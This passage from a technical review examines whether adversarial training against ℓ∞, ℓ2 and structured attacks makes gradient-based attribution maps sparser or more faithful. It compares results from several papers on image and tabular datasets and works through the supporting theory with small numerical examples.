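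Xu and colleagues also prove that the lasso is unstable with respect to its training data. If every feature in a dataset appears twice, putting all the weight on the first copies fits as well as putting it on the second copies. They construct a case in which removing a single training example allows the solution to switch from one to the other. Adversarial training has the same ambiguity when features are duplicated, because moving weight between identical copies changes neither $\langle w, x\rangle$ nor $\|w\|_1$. For example, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same adversarial loss, although the first pair is sparser. Two training runs on nearly the same data could therefore produce models with identical predictions on every input where the copies agree. IG would describe both models exactly and could still credit different features.

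## Deep networks: sparsity gains on five datasets and a conflicting result on road signs

The proof that adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features does not apply to deep networks, because no pixel in them has a weight of its own. Chalasani and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training would still make attributions sparser, with little loss of accuracy, and would do so better than an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. Their results on five public datasets, published in 2020, mostly support the conjecture. A 2025 study of road-sign classifiers found the opposite effect on one of its two datasets.

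### Three kinds of training on five datasets

Three of the datasets contain images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The other two are tables. Mushroom describes about 8,000 mushrooms by 22 categorical attributes, and the model predicts which are edible. Spambase describes 4,601 emails by 57 numbers, and the model predicts which are spam. Chalasani and colleagues used logistic regression for the tables. For the images, they used the deep networks that Madry and colleagues had trained for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which reported the strongest defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the time.

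On each dataset, they trained one model naturally, one against an ℓ∞ attacker, and one naturally but with $\lambda$ times the ℓ1-norm of the weights added to the loss. For each of the other two models, the table gives the average Gini index of its attributions minus the natural model's, and the drop in accuracy on unaltered test data.

| Dataset | Attribution | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy drop | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy drop |
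|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IG | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | DeepSHAP | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepSHAP | 0.08 | 4.7% | 0.003 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | IG | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | IG | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | IG | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

DeepSHAP results are missing for CIFAR-10 because the DeepSHAP software did not handle that network well. The tables leave out DeepSHAP because its averages were almost the same as those of IG.

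On the image datasets, adversarial training increased sparsity several times as much as the ℓ1 penalty did. The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network had both sparser attributions and higher accuracy than the penalised one. On MNIST, the penalised network lost only half as much accuracy as the adversarially trained one, so a stronger penalty might have closed some of the gap in sparsity. Chalasani and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy against sparsity for a range of budgets and penalties on four datasets, and they report that adversarial training had the better trade-off on all four. This advantage is hard to see in the Spambase figures above, where adversarial training gained an extra 0.02 of Gini index over the penalty but lost an extra 0.8% of accuracy.

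On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained networks had four times as many updates as the natural and penalised ones, so training length is a possible confounder. On CIFAR-10, all three types of network had 70,000 updates, so longer training cannot explain the gain. The paper does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

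Gains on different datasets are also not directly comparable. Suppose only a share $p$ of an input's features can have a non-zero score. If $G'$ is the Gini index among those features alone, the index for the whole vector is

$$G = 1 - p\,(1 - G').$$

A gain of 0.06 in $G$ is then a gain of $0.06/p$ in $G'$. The encoded Mushroom inputs have 120 entries, of which 22 are ones, so with an all-zero baseline only those 22 can have a nonzero score. Here $p$ is 0.18, and the gain among those entries is about 0.33. About a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are not black, so with a black baseline the gain of 0.06 becomes about 0.3 among the pixels of the digit. CIFAR-10 photographs contain few pure black pixels, so $p$ is close to 1 and the gain of 0.081 barely changes. Measured by $G'$, the effect is much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the table lists a larger gain for CIFAR-10.

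The budgets differ just as much. The CIFAR-10 budget was a single grey level out of 255, and the attacker took only two steps to find each perturbation. On the same scale, the budgets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were about 76 and 25 grey levels. Research on robustness usually allows 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. The public code repository *pytorch adversarial training* lists 86.66% accuracy on unaltered images for a network trained at that budget, compared with about 95% for similar networks trained naturally. The 0.57% drop in accuracy therefore comes from resisting a very weak attacker, though training against that attacker still made the attributions noticeably sparser.

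None of these results tests faithfulness. Chalasani and colleagues measured accuracy and sparsity and showed example maps, but they ran no removal test. This matters little for the two tabular datasets, because IG is exact for logistic regression. When they averaged the absolute IG scores over the Mushroom test set, several attributes with a substantial effect on the natural model had almost none on the adversarially trained one, which means that the second model ignores them. Whether the deep networks' attributions are faithful remains an open question.

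### Why an ℓ1 penalty on weights does less in a deep network

Chalasani and colleagues suggest that the penalty nearly matched adversarial training on tabular data because sparse weights give sparse IG scores in one-layer models. They do not test an explanation for the gap on images. One possible explanation is that convolutional networks slide small filters across the whole image, so each filter weight applies to almost every pixel. Setting one weight to zero removes that connection everywhere but can leave every pixel in the computation.

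A filter with sparser weights can give a less sparse attribution. For example, a toy network slides a two-pixel filter along a row of four pixels and adds up the outputs at the three positions. With filter weights (1, 0), the output is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, so the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 0) and its Gini index is 0.25. With filter weights (1, −1), the output is $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_2 - x_3) + (x_3 - x_4)$. The middle pixels cancel, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0, −1) and its Gini index is 0.5.

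In a deep network, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights can conflict with adversarial training. For example, the penalty favors the weights (1, 0), whose norm is 1, over (1, −1), whose norm is 2. Adversarial training favors (1, −1), because an ℓ∞ attacker can then change the output by only $2\varepsilon$, compared with $3\varepsilon$ for (1, 0). In a one-layer model, the penalty and adversarial training act on the same numbers, because the gradient of the score is the weight vector.

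The gradient of a deep network also changes from image to image. A bird may be on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, so a classifier that uses few pixels in each may still need every pixel position. Unlike a penalty on the weights, which is the same for all images, the adversarial loss depends on the gradient at each training image, so attributions can be sparse in different places on different images.

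Even in logistic regression, adversarial training sometimes works better than an ℓ1 penalty. *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets* (Chalasani, Sadagopan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, predicted responses to online advertisements from datasets with around 100,000 sparse features. On some of them, adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 reduced the number of significant weights by a factor of 20 and barely changed how well the model ranked likely responders. An ℓ1 penalty strong enough to concentrate the weights as much made the ranking much worse.

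The 2018 paper also has an artificial dataset with known irrelevant features. Eight identical features agree with the label 70% of the time, and eight others are random, so they agree with it 50% of the time on average. With 700 training examples, some random features agree with the label more than half the time by chance. Natural training gave the useful features a total absolute weight of 0.724 and the random ones 0.661. Adversarial training with a budget of 1.0 reduced these totals to 0.205 and 0.001, and test accuracy was 67.6% with both methods. An attribution for the adversarially trained model would therefore be sparser, faithful to the model, and correct about which features matter for the task.

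However, all the features in that experiment are +1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget of 1.0 can bring the margin of every example down to zero or below. No weights can then do better than all zeros, so the remaining 0.205 must be there because training had not reached the optimum. The experiment shows that the useless weights disappear first, as the one-step theorem predicts, but it doesn't show that the useful ones remain once training converges.

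### Adversarial training and pruning on road signs

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for a less compute-intensive way to get clear saliency maps in vehicles. They tested pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster. They used two traffic sign datasets. LISA has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 American types, some as small as 6 by 6 pixels. GTSRB has more than 50,000 images of 43 German types. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on both datasets. For LISA they also used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50.

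For adversarial training they used projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a budget of 0.01, and they repeated the LISA experiment with a budget of 0.1. They computed three kinds of attribution, the plain input gradient, IG and SmoothGrad, and compared their Gini indices with those of naturally trained networks:

| Network and dataset | Budget | Input gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
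| VGG-16, LISA | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| VGG-16, LISA | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-18, LISA | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

(The paper's caption assigns the results at the larger budget to ResNet. The pruned models listed beside them have exactly the same values as the pruned VGG-16 models, so they probably belong to VGG-16.)

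Suwal and colleagues write that adversarial training often makes explanations noisier on low-resolution datasets such as LISA and GTSRB, but their Gini indices support this only for LISA. On GTSRB, the adversarially trained network had sparser attributions under all three methods. This agrees with Chalasani and colleagues, although their gains were larger. On LISA, the larger perturbation budget raised the index by 0.02 or 0.03, but it stayed below that of the naturally trained network. The maps look sparser at that budget, as Suwal and colleagues say, but accuracy fell from about 97% to 93%.

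Pruning did not make the attributions sparser by this measure either. Suwal and colleagues removed 10% to 20% of the weights, either individually or as whole filters and channels, before training in some networks and after training in others. Pruning after training changed the index by at most 0.01 for VGG-16 and by at most 0.03, in either direction, for ResNet-18. Pruning VGG-16 before training on LISA lowered the index by 0.04 to 0.06 when they removed individual weights and by 0.21 to 0.25 when they removed whole filters. Most pruned networks still had sparser attributions on LISA than the adversarially trained one, but only because adversarial training had lowered the index. On GTSRB, the adversarially trained network had sparser attributions than every pruned one.

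Suwal and colleagues acknowledge that the Gini index does not show the improvement they see. They support their claim of clearer maps with examples, such as a pedestrian sign on which the pruned networks' maps highlight the outline of the figure. Such examples are evidence of plausibility. They also argue that pruning lowers the ℓ2-norm of the input gradient, but they neither prove nor measure this, and a smaller gradient may be no more concentrated than a large one. Their Gini results are consistent with the weak effect of the ℓ1 penalty on images. Removing weights from a deep network by either method does little to concentrate its attributions on fewer pixels.

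### Removal tests on the road-sign networks

Unlike Chalasani and colleagues, Suwal and colleagues tested faithfulness. They used ROAD, removing the highest-ranked pixels first, and treated a steeper drop in accuracy as a sign of a more faithful attribution. For VGG-16 on LISA, accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned networks than for the natural and adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained network did better with the larger budget but remained behind the pruned ones.

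In the other two comparisons, the sparsity and ROAD results conflict. On GTSRB, adversarial training made the attributions sparser but gave the worst ROAD result, because accuracy fell most slowly as pixels were removed. The natural network's curve for the input gradient overlapped with those of the pruned networks. With ResNet-18 on LISA, adversarial training made the input gradient less sparse, yet accuracy fell faster than for any other network until half of the pixels had been removed. The natural ResNet-18's curve was almost flat, which Suwal and colleagues interpret as a sign that its explanations are unfaithful.

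A curve may also be flat because the network can still recognise a sign after ROAD has filled in the gaps, even if the attribution ranked the pixels perfectly. Suppose removing the top-ranked fifth of the pixels lowers one network's accuracy from 98% to 60%, and removing a random fifth lowers it to 62%. A second network falls only to 85% without its top-ranked pixels, but stays at 97% without a random fifth. The first network has the steeper curve, but its attribution is hardly better than chance at finding important pixels, and the second network's is much better. Suwal and colleagues describe no control with random pixels, so their curves do not separate the quality of the attributions from how well each network tolerates missing pixels. Both pruning and adversarial training could easily change that tolerance.

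The disagreement is still evidence against using sparsity as a proxy for faithfulness. If sparser attributions were reliably more faithful, this study should have shown it on GTSRB, but there the sparser attributions were less faithful.

### Why LISA might differ

Suwal and colleagues explain the conflict by image size. They cite Chalasani and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training produces sparser maps on larger datasets such as ImageNet, and say the effect does not carry over to small images. But Chalasani and colleagues ran no experiments on ImageNet. Their images were 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels, and adversarial training made the attributions sparser on all three image datasets. The gain on GTSRB is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The choice of attribution method can't explain the conflict either, since IG attributions became sparser on CIFAR-10 and less sparse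 on LISA.

Of the possible explanations, Suwal and colleagues varied only the attack budget. They do not state the norm or the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the norm is ℓ∞, as is usual with this attack, the smaller budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels, more than the single grey level that was enough on CIFAR-10. If they first standardised the images, which typically means dividing by about 0.25, it was closer to 0.6 grey levels. A weak attack would be consistent with the VGG-16 result on LISA, where adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. But the larger budget would be at least 6 grey levels under either assumption, and the attributions were still less sparse than the naturally trained network's. Too small a budget can therefore be at most part of the explanation, unless the effect depends on the budget very differently on road signs.

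The quality of the adversarial training is a more promising explanation, though neither paper tests it. Suwal and colleagues report accuracy only on unaltered images, so it is unclear how robust their networks became. ResNet-18's training seems to have gone wrong, since its accuracy on LISA fell from 98.3% to 84.2% under a budget that hardly affected VGG-16. LISA is also small, with about 170 signs per class on average, compared with more than 1,100 images per class in GTSRB and 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10. Adversarial training generally needs more data than natural training. It raised sparsity on the two larger datasets and lowered it on the small one, which is consistent with a shortage of data. With only three datasets this is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by training on a small random subset of GTSRB.

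The last candidate is how the Gini index was calculated. Dividing every score in a map by the largest score leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant to every score changes it. Chalasani and colleagues take absolute values first. Suwal and colleagues' formula sorts the scores as they are, and their description does not mention absolute values. A map with scores (−1, 0, 0, 1) has an index of 0.5 if absolute values are taken. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 instead, as plotting software often does, gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) and an index of 0.375. A map with scores (1, 1, 0, 0) has an index of 0.5 under both procedures. Two equally sparse maps can therefore differ by 0.125 because one contains negative scores, which is more than twice the largest difference between natural and adversarial training on LISA.

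## Two-layer networks: why the attack norm decides whether gradients become sparse

The proof for one-layer models works on the weights, which are also the input gradient. A network with a hidden layer has a different gradient at every input, so an explanation has to deal with the gradients directly. Lunk and colleagues offer one for two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer. In their theory, training against ℓ∞ attacks should make gradients sparse, but training against ℓ2 attacks should not. They found the same pattern in a much deeper network.

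### The gradient penalty inside adversarial training

Over a small enough distance, the loss is nearly linear in the input, so the most that an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can add to it is about $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_\star .$$

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this for attacks in any ℓp-norm. With a small budget, adversarial training is therefore close to natural training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and the attack's norm determines how the penalty measures size. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their penalties, in units of $\varepsilon$, can differ:

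| Attack | Penalised norm | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.71 |

An ℓ2 attacker gains the same from both gradients. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features at once and gains 41% more from the second gradient, so training against ℓ∞ attacks favors the first. Lyu and colleagues found the ℓ1 penalty "unnatural" because it does not treat all directions alike, and they preferred the ℓ2 version. But that unequal treatment is useful for anyone who wants sparse gradients.

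But training also has to separate the classes, and gradients that do this equally well can have different norms. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in one feature and by 0.8 in another, and a linear score has to differ by 1 between the classes. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.61, 0.49) both achieve this. Their ℓ1-norms are 1 and 1.10, so an ℓ∞ attack favors dropping the weaker feature. Their ℓ2-norms are 1 and 0.78, so an ℓ2 attack favors keeping both. If the two features were equally useful, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would both have an ℓ1-norm of 1, and the ℓ∞ attack would favor neither.

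All of this relies on the linear approximation. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) derives the attack from a desired penalty and bounds the approximation's error for small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested the approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained some convolutional networks with an explicit ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty and others on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. As they varied the strength of training, each penalty gave nearly the same gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability as the attack it should match. They measured vulnerability with attacks of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 grey levels. At the more usual limit of 8 grey levels, the curvature of the loss may matter more.

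### Earlier work on penalising gradients

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared ℓ2-norm of the loss gradient, to make them harder to attack and easier to explain. They credit the idea to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it with small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and letters in assorted fonts (notMNIST).

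They found that the penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense than those of natural or adversarially trained networks, but they made no quantitative claim about this. They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different target digit. For the penalised network on MNIST, people thought the target digit was the best label in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.0% for the natural network. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This is evidence of plausibility from a small study. The apparent improvement in the maps also complicates the link between sparsity and readability, because an ℓ2 penalty does not favor sparse gradients.

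Ross and Doshi-Velez also make an argument about faithfulness. Methods such as SmoothGrad produce a clean map by averaging away noise in the gradient, but if the network is sensitive to background pixels, the clean map hides that weakness. A gradient penalty makes the network itself less sensitive.

Penalising the gradient only at the training images may leave it large elsewhere. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) reports that it was hard to make gradients very small with such a penalty and that the penalty did not protect against attacks, so its method also penalises the gradient at an adversarial example near each training image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the simpler penalty did protect, at least against their weak attacks, but that during training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on test images. Since people mostly want explanations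 for new images, gradients measured during training could be misleadingly small.

### The objective in the theorem

Lunk and colleagues study networks of the form $f(x) = b_0 + \sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x + b_i)$ that separate two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Their objective is the average loss on $n$ training examples, plus $\varepsilon$ times a total variation term, plus $\lambda$ times weight decay, which is half the sum of the squared weights $a_i$ and $w_i$. The total variation is

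$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} \frac{\sup f - f(x_i)}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} \frac{f(x_i) - \inf f}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where the supremum and infimum run over all inputs within the budget of $x_i$. Each fraction is how far an attacker can push the score towards the wrong class, divided by the budget. As the budget shrinks, the fraction approaches the dual norm of $\nabla f$ at that example.

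If the loss is $|f(x) - y|$ and scores stay between 0 and 1, this objective without weight decay is exactly adversarial training. An example of class 0 with a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.3. An attacker who can raise the score to 0.5 adds 0.2 to the loss, and the total variation term adds the same amount.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the two objectives can differ greatly. If an attacker can lower the score of a class 1 example by 0.5, the total variation term adds 0.5 to that example's loss whatever the score was. Adversarial training adds 0.497 if the score was −5, a confident mistake, but only 0.004 if it was 5, a confident correct answer. The theorem's objective therefore penalizes the gradients of confident, correct predictions much more than standard adversarial training does. Lunk and colleagues describe the two as only loosely equivalent and compare them experimentally.

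### What the theorem proves

The theorem follows the best networks under this objective as the numbers of examples $n$ and hidden neurons $m$ grow and both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ go to zero. It requires that

$$\frac{\log^{3/2} n}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}} \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon} \to \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is positive and finite. One choice that works is $m = n$ and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$, which gives $\alpha = 1$. With probability one, some subsequence of the networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the lowest value of

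$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_\star\, \mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the inputs, so the first term is the average dual norm of the gradient. The second term is the Barron semi-norm, which measures the complexity of $f$ by the smallest weight-decay penalty of any two-layer network, of finite or infinite width, that represents it.

The proof divides the objective by $\varepsilon$ because the penalties vanish in the limit, and without the division one could show only that the networks approach some best classifier. But dividing also magnifies the errors from using finitely many samples (roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$) and finitely many neurons (roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$), so the budget must shrink more slowly than either. Lunk and colleagues then show that no sequence of networks can do better in the limit than the value given by the formula above, and that for any best classifier,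 some sequence achieves that value. Weight decay keeps the weights bounded, so a convergent subsequence exists.

A linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ makes the result more concrete. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so with ℓ∞ attacks the first term is $\|w\|_1$. For the second, a single hidden neuron with a large enough bias is active on every input and can represent the whole function, using output weight $a$ and input weights $w/a$. Its weight decay is $(a^2 + \|w\|_2^2/a^2)/2$, and the smallest possible value of this is $\|w\|_2$. The full penalty is therefore

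$$\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2 ,$$

which resembles the elastic net, a relative of the lasso that adds a squared ℓ2-norm to the ℓ1 penalty. With ℓ2 attacks the penalty would be $(1+\alpha)\|w\|_2$, which does not favor sparse weights at all.

The ℓ∞ version favors them more strongly when $\alpha$ is smaller. In the earlier example with class differences of 1 and 0.8, putting all the weight on the stronger feature is optimal only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.25. Above that, weight decay spreads some weight to the weaker feature. Lunk and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.01 or less in their experiments with two-layer networks, so the ℓ1 term should dominate there.

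### When the gradient norm affects the limit

In the limit, the gradient norm only decides between classifiers that share the lowest possible expected loss. With cross-entropy there is only one such classifier, because the theorem assumes that inputs can occur anywhere in the region it covers, and at each input only the log odds of the two classes minimise the expected loss. The networks therefore approach the same function whichever norm the attacker uses, and the data determine how sparse its gradient is. With the loss $|f(x) - y|$, more than one score minimises the expected loss only at inputs where both classes are equally likely.

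The penalty has more influence on a finite dataset, where many networks fit the training images about equally well and the penalty can affect which one training finds. The theorem's limit is therefore a poor guide to how sparse a network trained on real images will be, although the theorem gives good reason to think the ℓ1-norm of the gradient is the right quantity to examine. The limit is also far from realistic dataset sizes. With $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$, the first quantity that has to vanish is still about 5 at a million examples and falls below 1 only at tens of trillions, though these figures are only a rough indication because the proof doesn't specify its constants.

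Lunk and colleagues illustrate the tie-breaking with an artificial two-dimensional dataset. In a central square both labels are equally likely, and in the surrounding regions one label has 90% probability. Natural training on 1,000 points gave a jagged decision boundary inside the square. With ℓ∞ attacks, both adversarial training and the total variation objective gave a simpler boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient involves only one feature. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundary ran roughly along a diagonal.

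The labels require the boundary to join opposite corners of the square. In a unit square, the diagonal has length 1.41 and a route along two sides has length 2. If the data are evenly spread, the ℓ2 version of the total variation measures ordinary length, so the diagonal minimizes it. The ℓ∞ version multiplies the diagonal's length by 1.41, so both routes total 2. ℓ∞ training therefore allows axis-parallel boundaries here but does not require them, just as it did not favor either of two equally useful features.

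### Sparsity in trained networks

The experiment closest to the theorem trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients was about 0.12 after natural training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after ℓ∞ adversarial training and 0.22 with the total variation objective. These two objectives gave similar results even though they are not equivalent for cross-entropy, the loss used in the experiment.

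These values are still low on a scale that runs to 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 entries, and a vector with that many entries of independent Gaussian noise has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. For a gradient with a fixed Euclidean norm, going from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the ℓ1-norm by 9%. That is a real change in the predicted direction, but the gradient is still spread over a great many pixels.

To study deeper networks, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, using five random seeds for each. They also measured ResNet50 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. In both cases, networks trained with larger budgets had gradients with higher Hoyer sparsity and a larger share of entries below each fixed cut-off. Training with a small budget substantially lowered the average ℓ1-norm, raised sparsity, and kept accuracy close to that of natural training.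 The CIFAR-10 results varied little between seeds.

A histogram for ResNet50 shows that the robust network's gradient entries cluster much closer to zero than the natural network's, although very few are exactly zero. Part of this difference is that the robust network's gradients are smaller overall, which affects the fixed cut-offs but not Hoyer sparsity. The smaller scale does not explain the cleaner pictures, because Lunk and colleagues rescaled each map to the range 0 to 1 before drawing it.

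For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks also had sparser and more structured gradients than the natural one for "goldfish" and "tennis ball", neither of which was in the picture. This is only one image, but it suggests that sparsity is a general feature of these networks' gradients rather than a sign that the networks have identified the evidence for the correct label.

Lunk and colleagues ran two further experiments with ResNet18 to test the role of the norm. In the first, they trained naturally with different amounts of weight decay, and Hoyer sparsity barely changed. In the second, they fixed the weight decay and trained against ℓ2 attacks. The attacks were strong enough to change both accuracy and the ℓ1-norm of the gradients, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise and even fell somewhat as the attack budget grew. If robustness or smaller gradients were enough to produce sparsity,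 ℓ2 training should have produced it too.

The attack norm, which Suwal and colleagues do not state, may be another reason for the conflicting results on road signs, but it cannot easily explain why the same training recipe raised sparsity on one dataset and lowered it on the other.

### Conflicting evidence on the norm

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the choice of attack norm hardly mattered. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the average ℓ1-norm and ℓ2-norm of the loss gradient were almost perfectly proportional, and the ratio was the same for every training method, including adversarial training with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the ratio of the two norms, so a constant ratio implies little or no change in sparsity. They suggest that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance. If so, training would change the overall size of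 the gradient but not how evenly it is spread across the entries.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A 9% change in the ratio, like the one in the two-layer networks, would be easy to miss on a plot of one norm against the other if both vary widely between networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also averaged each norm over all images before comparing them, which gives more weight to images with large gradients. They measured the gradient of the loss, which with ten classes mixes the gradients of all ten scores, while Lunk and colleagues measured the gradient of a class score. Hoyer sparsity is the more direct test, and on present evidence the attack norm does matter for ResNet18. But the effect could be small in other networks, and repeating both measurements on the same networks would help settle the question.

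### What the theory leaves open

The proof covers two classes and one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes and perhaps to deep residual networks such as ResNets, but the mathematical framework they use does not exist for ordinary deep networks. The proof also requires weight decay to stay proportional to the attack budget. If weight decay shrinks more slowly than the budget, the gradient penalty drops out of the limit, and if it shrinks faster, the proof no longer controls the weights. This requirement looks more like a limitation of the proof than a condition for sparsity, because in the ResNet18 experiments weight decay stayed fixed while the budget varied.

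Lunk and colleagues also leave other attributions, including IG and SmoothGrad, to future work. This matters for faithfulness, which neither the theorem nor the experiments test. Lunk and colleagues note that the ℓ1 penalty encourages a zero gradient at many inputs and sparse gradients at the rest, which are mainly near the decision boundary. But a model can rely on a feature even where the gradient is zero, as in the flat one-feature function from Nielsen and colleagues' tutorial.

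The penalty can even favor a model of this kind. Suppose a single feature has class 0 concentrated near −1 and class 1 near 1. The score $(x+1)/2$ has a gradient of 0.5 everywhere. Another score stays at 0 up to $x = -0.5$, rises steadily to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Its gradient is zero at almost every example, so its gradient penalty is much lower. Yet moving the feature from 1 to −1 changes both scores from 1 to 0.

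## Choosing the attack to produce sparse or grouped attributions

If the attacker's norm determines which gradients training favors, a designer can choose the kind of attribution map they want and derive the attack that should produce it. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Shizhan Gong, Qi Dou and Farzan Farnia) takes this approach. Depending on the attack, training favors isolated pixels, patches of neighboring pixels, or the regions a human expert looks at.

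### From the desired map to the attack

In ordinary adversarial training, any change within the budget is free and any larger change is forbidden. Gong, Dou and Farnia replace this limit with a cost $h(\delta)$, which they subtract from the attacker's gain:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_\delta \; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta) - h(\delta)\Bigr].$$

The ordinary budget is the special case where $h$ is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$. If the loss is nearly linear around $x$, the attacker's best net gain is

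$$h^\star(g) = \sup_\delta \,\{\langle g, \delta\rangle - h(\delta)\},$$

which mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. Training against this attacker is then close to natural training with $h^\star(g)$ added to the loss. For well-behaved convex functions, taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function. A designer can therefore choose the penalty on the gradient first and take its conjugate to find the attacker's cost.

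Three penalties on the gradient lead to these attacks:

| Penalty on the gradient | What the attacker may do | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ | Change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$ |
| Group norm: $\varepsilon\sum_S \lVert g_S\rVert_2$ | Change each patch $S$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length | $\varepsilon\, g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert_2$ in each patch |
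| Elastic net: $\varepsilon_1\lVert g\rVert_1 + \varepsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ | Change each pixel by $\varepsilon_1$ for free, then pay $(\lvert\delta_i\rvert - \varepsilon_1)^2/4\varepsilon_2$ | $\varepsilon_1\,\mathrm{sgn}(g) + 2\varepsilon_2\, g$ |

Suppose four pixels form two patches, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) in the first patch and (0, 0.1) in the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the group-norm attacker changes the first patch by (0.06, 0.08) and the second by (0, 0.1). Both changes have length 0.1, although the second patch's gradient is only a tenth as long. Patches with small gradients are therefore changed by the same amount as patches with large ones, much as every feature of a one-layer model is changed by the same $\varepsilon$. Training against this attacker can drive the small gradients to zero.

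To see which pixels each penalty favors, take two pixels whose class averages differ by 1 and 0.8. As in the earlier example with these numbers, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.61, 0.49) separate the classes equally well. The penalties, in units of $\varepsilon$, are:

| Pixels used | ℓ1 | Group norm | Elastic net, $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger pixel only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
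| Both, in the same patch | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.71 |
| Both, in different patches | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.71 |

The ℓ1 penalty favors dropping the weaker pixel wherever it is. The group norm favors keeping it if it shares a patch with the stronger one, so the resulting map should consist of a few active blocks. With equal coefficients, the elastic net keeps both pixels whether or not they share a patch, but with a small enough $\varepsilon_2$ it drops the weaker one, as the ℓ1 penalty does.

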